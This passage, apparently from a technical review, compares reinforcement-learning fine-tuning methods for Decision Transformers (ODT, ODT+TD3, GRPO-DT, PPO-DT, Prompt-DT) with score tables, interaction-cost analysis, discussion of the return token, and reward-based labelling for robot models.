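| Random locomotion | 12.69 | 40.82 | 20.13 | 82.28 | 107.70 | 106.71 |
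| Medium locomotion | 59.88 | 102.21 | 85.13 | 111.18 | 116.66 | 129.61 |
| Adroit hand | 13.59 | 25.15 | 8.06 | 97.93 | 65.20 | 109.18 |
| AntMaze | 57.50 | 45.61 | 76.54 | 99.53 | 23.50 | 96.89 |

Online Decision Transformer (ODT) scores lowest of the fine-tuned methods on both locomotion rows and on Adroit, where fine-tuning lowered its score. Adding the TD3 gradient improves the score in every case. The two methods without a supervised loss reach expert level on locomotion even after pretraining on random behaviour, which contains hardly anything useful to imitate.

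GRPO-DT outscored ODT+TD3 on average, but its lead varied by dataset. On the medium locomotion data, half of the total gap comes from Walker medium, where GRPO-DT scored 158.3 and ODT+TD3 scored 103.3. On Hopper medium-replay, GRPO-DT scored 83.6, below both ODT+TD3 (107.9) and plain Online Decision Transformer, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 20.8. GRPO-DT beat ODT+TD3 on all six Adroit datasets, by 1 to 20 points.

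PPO-DT's results suggest that relabelling does not explain all of PPO's failures. Removing relabelling made PPO work well on locomotion, where the earlier attempt had failed. But on the standard AntMaze dataset PPO-DT scored 0, down from 50 before fine-tuning, and on both pen datasets it ended well below its starting point. PPO therefore needs a correct ratio, but that does not make it reliable when rewards are rare or when it must control a hand with more than 20 joints.

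These experiments don't include HalfCheetah, the robot on which the supervised method barely improved in 2022. Including it would have helped test whether reward gradients solve that problem too.

### The price in interaction

The comparison is by iteration, but the amount of training in an iteration differs greatly between methods. GRPO-DT trains on eight batches of 256 examples per iteration, while ODT and ODT+TD3 train on 300 batches. However, the policy gradient methods need several to tens of times as much experience, according to Luo and Zhu.

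The difference can be even larger on Hopper. Online Decision Transformer uses one episode per iteration, which is at most 1,000 steps, and PPO-DT uses eight, or at most 8,000 steps. With GRPO-DT's settings, an iteration has 512 attempts of up to 415 steps each. That is up to about 212,000 steps, more than the 200,000 that the 2022 experiments used for all of fine-tuning. Early iterations will use fewer steps because attempts end when the robot falls.

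The best method therefore depends on whether environment steps or network updates take longer. In a fast simulator, network updates take most of the time, which favours GRPO-DT. On a physical robot, 212,000 steps at 20 decisions a second would take almost three hours per iteration, and someone would have to return the robot to the same position for each attempt in a group. ODT+TD3 looks much more practical there because it reuses its old experience many times. Luo and Zhu did not compare the methods at an equal number of environment steps, so their scores measure what each can reach with plenty of interaction.

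According to its paper, GRPO-DT also has a practical advantage over ODT+TD3. It can start from any pretrained Decision Transformer-style model, and the paper applies it successfully to Reinformer, which predicts its own target return. ODT+TD3 can't simply take over an existing model, because it also has to train its Q-functions during offline pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on a handful of recordings

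The ranking of methods changes when fine-tuning involves no new interaction with the environment. In *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-Based Agents*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted pretrained Prompt-DT models to new tasks using only 50 recorded trajectories per task. Prompt-DT is a Decision Transformer that receives a short piece of a demonstration to identify the task. The tasks were running in a given direction, running at a given speed, and five robot-arm manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark.

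They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, PPO and a combined loss, which has the same form as that of ODT+TD3:

$$L = \lvert a - \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \rvert^2 - \alpha\, Q\big(s, \pi_\theta(s)\big)$$

They also varied which weights to train: the whole network, small added modules (an adaptor), or a separate small policy whose output is added to the frozen model's (a decorator). The table shows average returns over the four groups of tasks after training on expert recordings. Before fine-tuning, the average was 284.1.

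| Weights trained | Supervised | GRPO | PPO | Supervised plus Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 336.1 | 325.2 | 329.6 | 372.1 |
| Adaptor | 331.7 | 333.2 | 327.7 | 335.9 |
| Decorator | 321.7 | 313.0 | 323.0 | 334.2 |

GRPO and PPO have no clear advantage over imitation here, and when they train the whole network they do slightly worse. The combined loss is best in every row. Its large lead in the first row comes mostly from the robot arm, where it scored 553 against 441 for supervised training. The averages combine raw returns on different scales, so tasks with large returns count for more.

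The difference in training data helps explain the contrast with Luo and Zhu's results. GRPO-DT generates hundreds of new attempts from its current policy in every iteration and compares attempts that start from the same state. With 50 fixed recordings, there are no new attempts to compare, and the ratios must correct for a policy that did not collect the data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO is at a disadvantage in this setting, but they included it because its loss still yields a gradient.

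In experiments, the reward-based methods sometimes did better when all the reward came at the end of the episode. With few recordings, the value estimates for intermediate states are poor, and ordinary training targets pass these errors back from step to step. Moving the reward to the end makes the targets depend more on what actually happened. GRPO, however, did much worse with rewards at the end.

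The experiments suggest that a supervised loss helps most when interaction is scarce, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour whose results are known. When interaction is plentiful, the agent can test its own actions, and the supervised loss mainly slows its learning.

### What the return token still does

Decision Transformer needs its return token because reward enters its training only through the return. When reward enters through an advantage or a Q-function, the token is less necessary.

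In GRPO-DT, every Hopper episode starts with a target return of 7,200, which falls by the reward earned at each step. The policy trains on the same running targets it used when acting. For a robot that earns about 3 per step, the target mainly indicates how many steps have passed. A starting target of 1,000 would be an input that fine-tuning never covered.

Fine-tuning also makes little use of the history. On 14 of the 17 datasets, Luo and Zhu set the context length during fine-tuning to a single step, so the transformer receives only the current state and the running target. It pretrains as a sequence model with up to 20 steps of context, but afterwards it is close to an ordinary policy network.

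Luo and Zhu defend the return token by pointing out that an earlier PPO method for multi-agent problems left it out, which in effect reduced the Decision Transformer to behavioural cloning. This argument holds for supervised pretraining, where removing the return removes all information about reward, but it is less convincing for fine-tuning with PPO, where the advantages contain that information and a policy can still learn without a return input. Their ablations all keep the token, so they do not show whether it helps.

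Indirect evidence suggests that the user loses control over the return with ODT+TD3. Yang and Zhang group it with QT and QCS, which followed the target return less closely than Decision Transformer did, but their tests were offline and did not include ODT+TD3. Online Decision Transformer, which has no Q-function, had already stopped responding to most targets, so reward gradients are at most an additional cause.

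Yang and Zhang's own method gives the return token a new function inside reward-driven learning. Training a Q-function requires an action for the next state, and they ask the policy for that action with a fixed amount $\Delta$ added to the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{m=1,2} Q_m\big(s', \pi(s', g + \Delta)\big)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the policy reproduces typical behaviour from the data, and the Q-function learns roughly what the behaviour policy would earn. The paper proves under idealised assumptions that if $\Delta$ is so large that the target exceeds every return in the data, the Q-function converges to the value of the best behaviour the data support. In tests on HalfCheetah's medium data with offsets from 0 to 10,000, larger offsets generally raised the score but made the model follow the requested return slightly less closely. Very small offsets also made it follow the request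 less closely, especially when the requested return was low.

After training, higher targets made the robot run faster and lower ones made it move more cautiously. No one seems to have tried to keep this range of policies during online fine-tuning, which would require training with low targets as well as high ones.

### Reward as a label for robots

Large robot models are mostly still trained with a supervised loss, and reward instead determines the label on each action. Physical Intelligence did this with π\*0.6, partly because the model does not readily provide the action probabilities that an importance ratio needs. *VLAW* (2026) notes that this is common among the best vision-language-action models.

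Amin and colleagues argue that labels let the policy learn from all earlier data, including demonstrations and old attempts, whereas PPO needs fresh data from the current policy. *VLAW* uses the robot's real attempts to improve a learned simulator, then generates more attempts in that simulator. It updates the policy only by supervised learning on the real and simulated attempts.

Methods such as π\*0.6 first estimate a score and then turn it into a positive or negative label. *ALIGN* (October 2026) trains a model to predict the label directly, and studies how best to feed it into the part of the network that generates the movements. Decision Transformer researchers had faced the same question with the return token, which the network could ignore if it had an easier way to predict the action.
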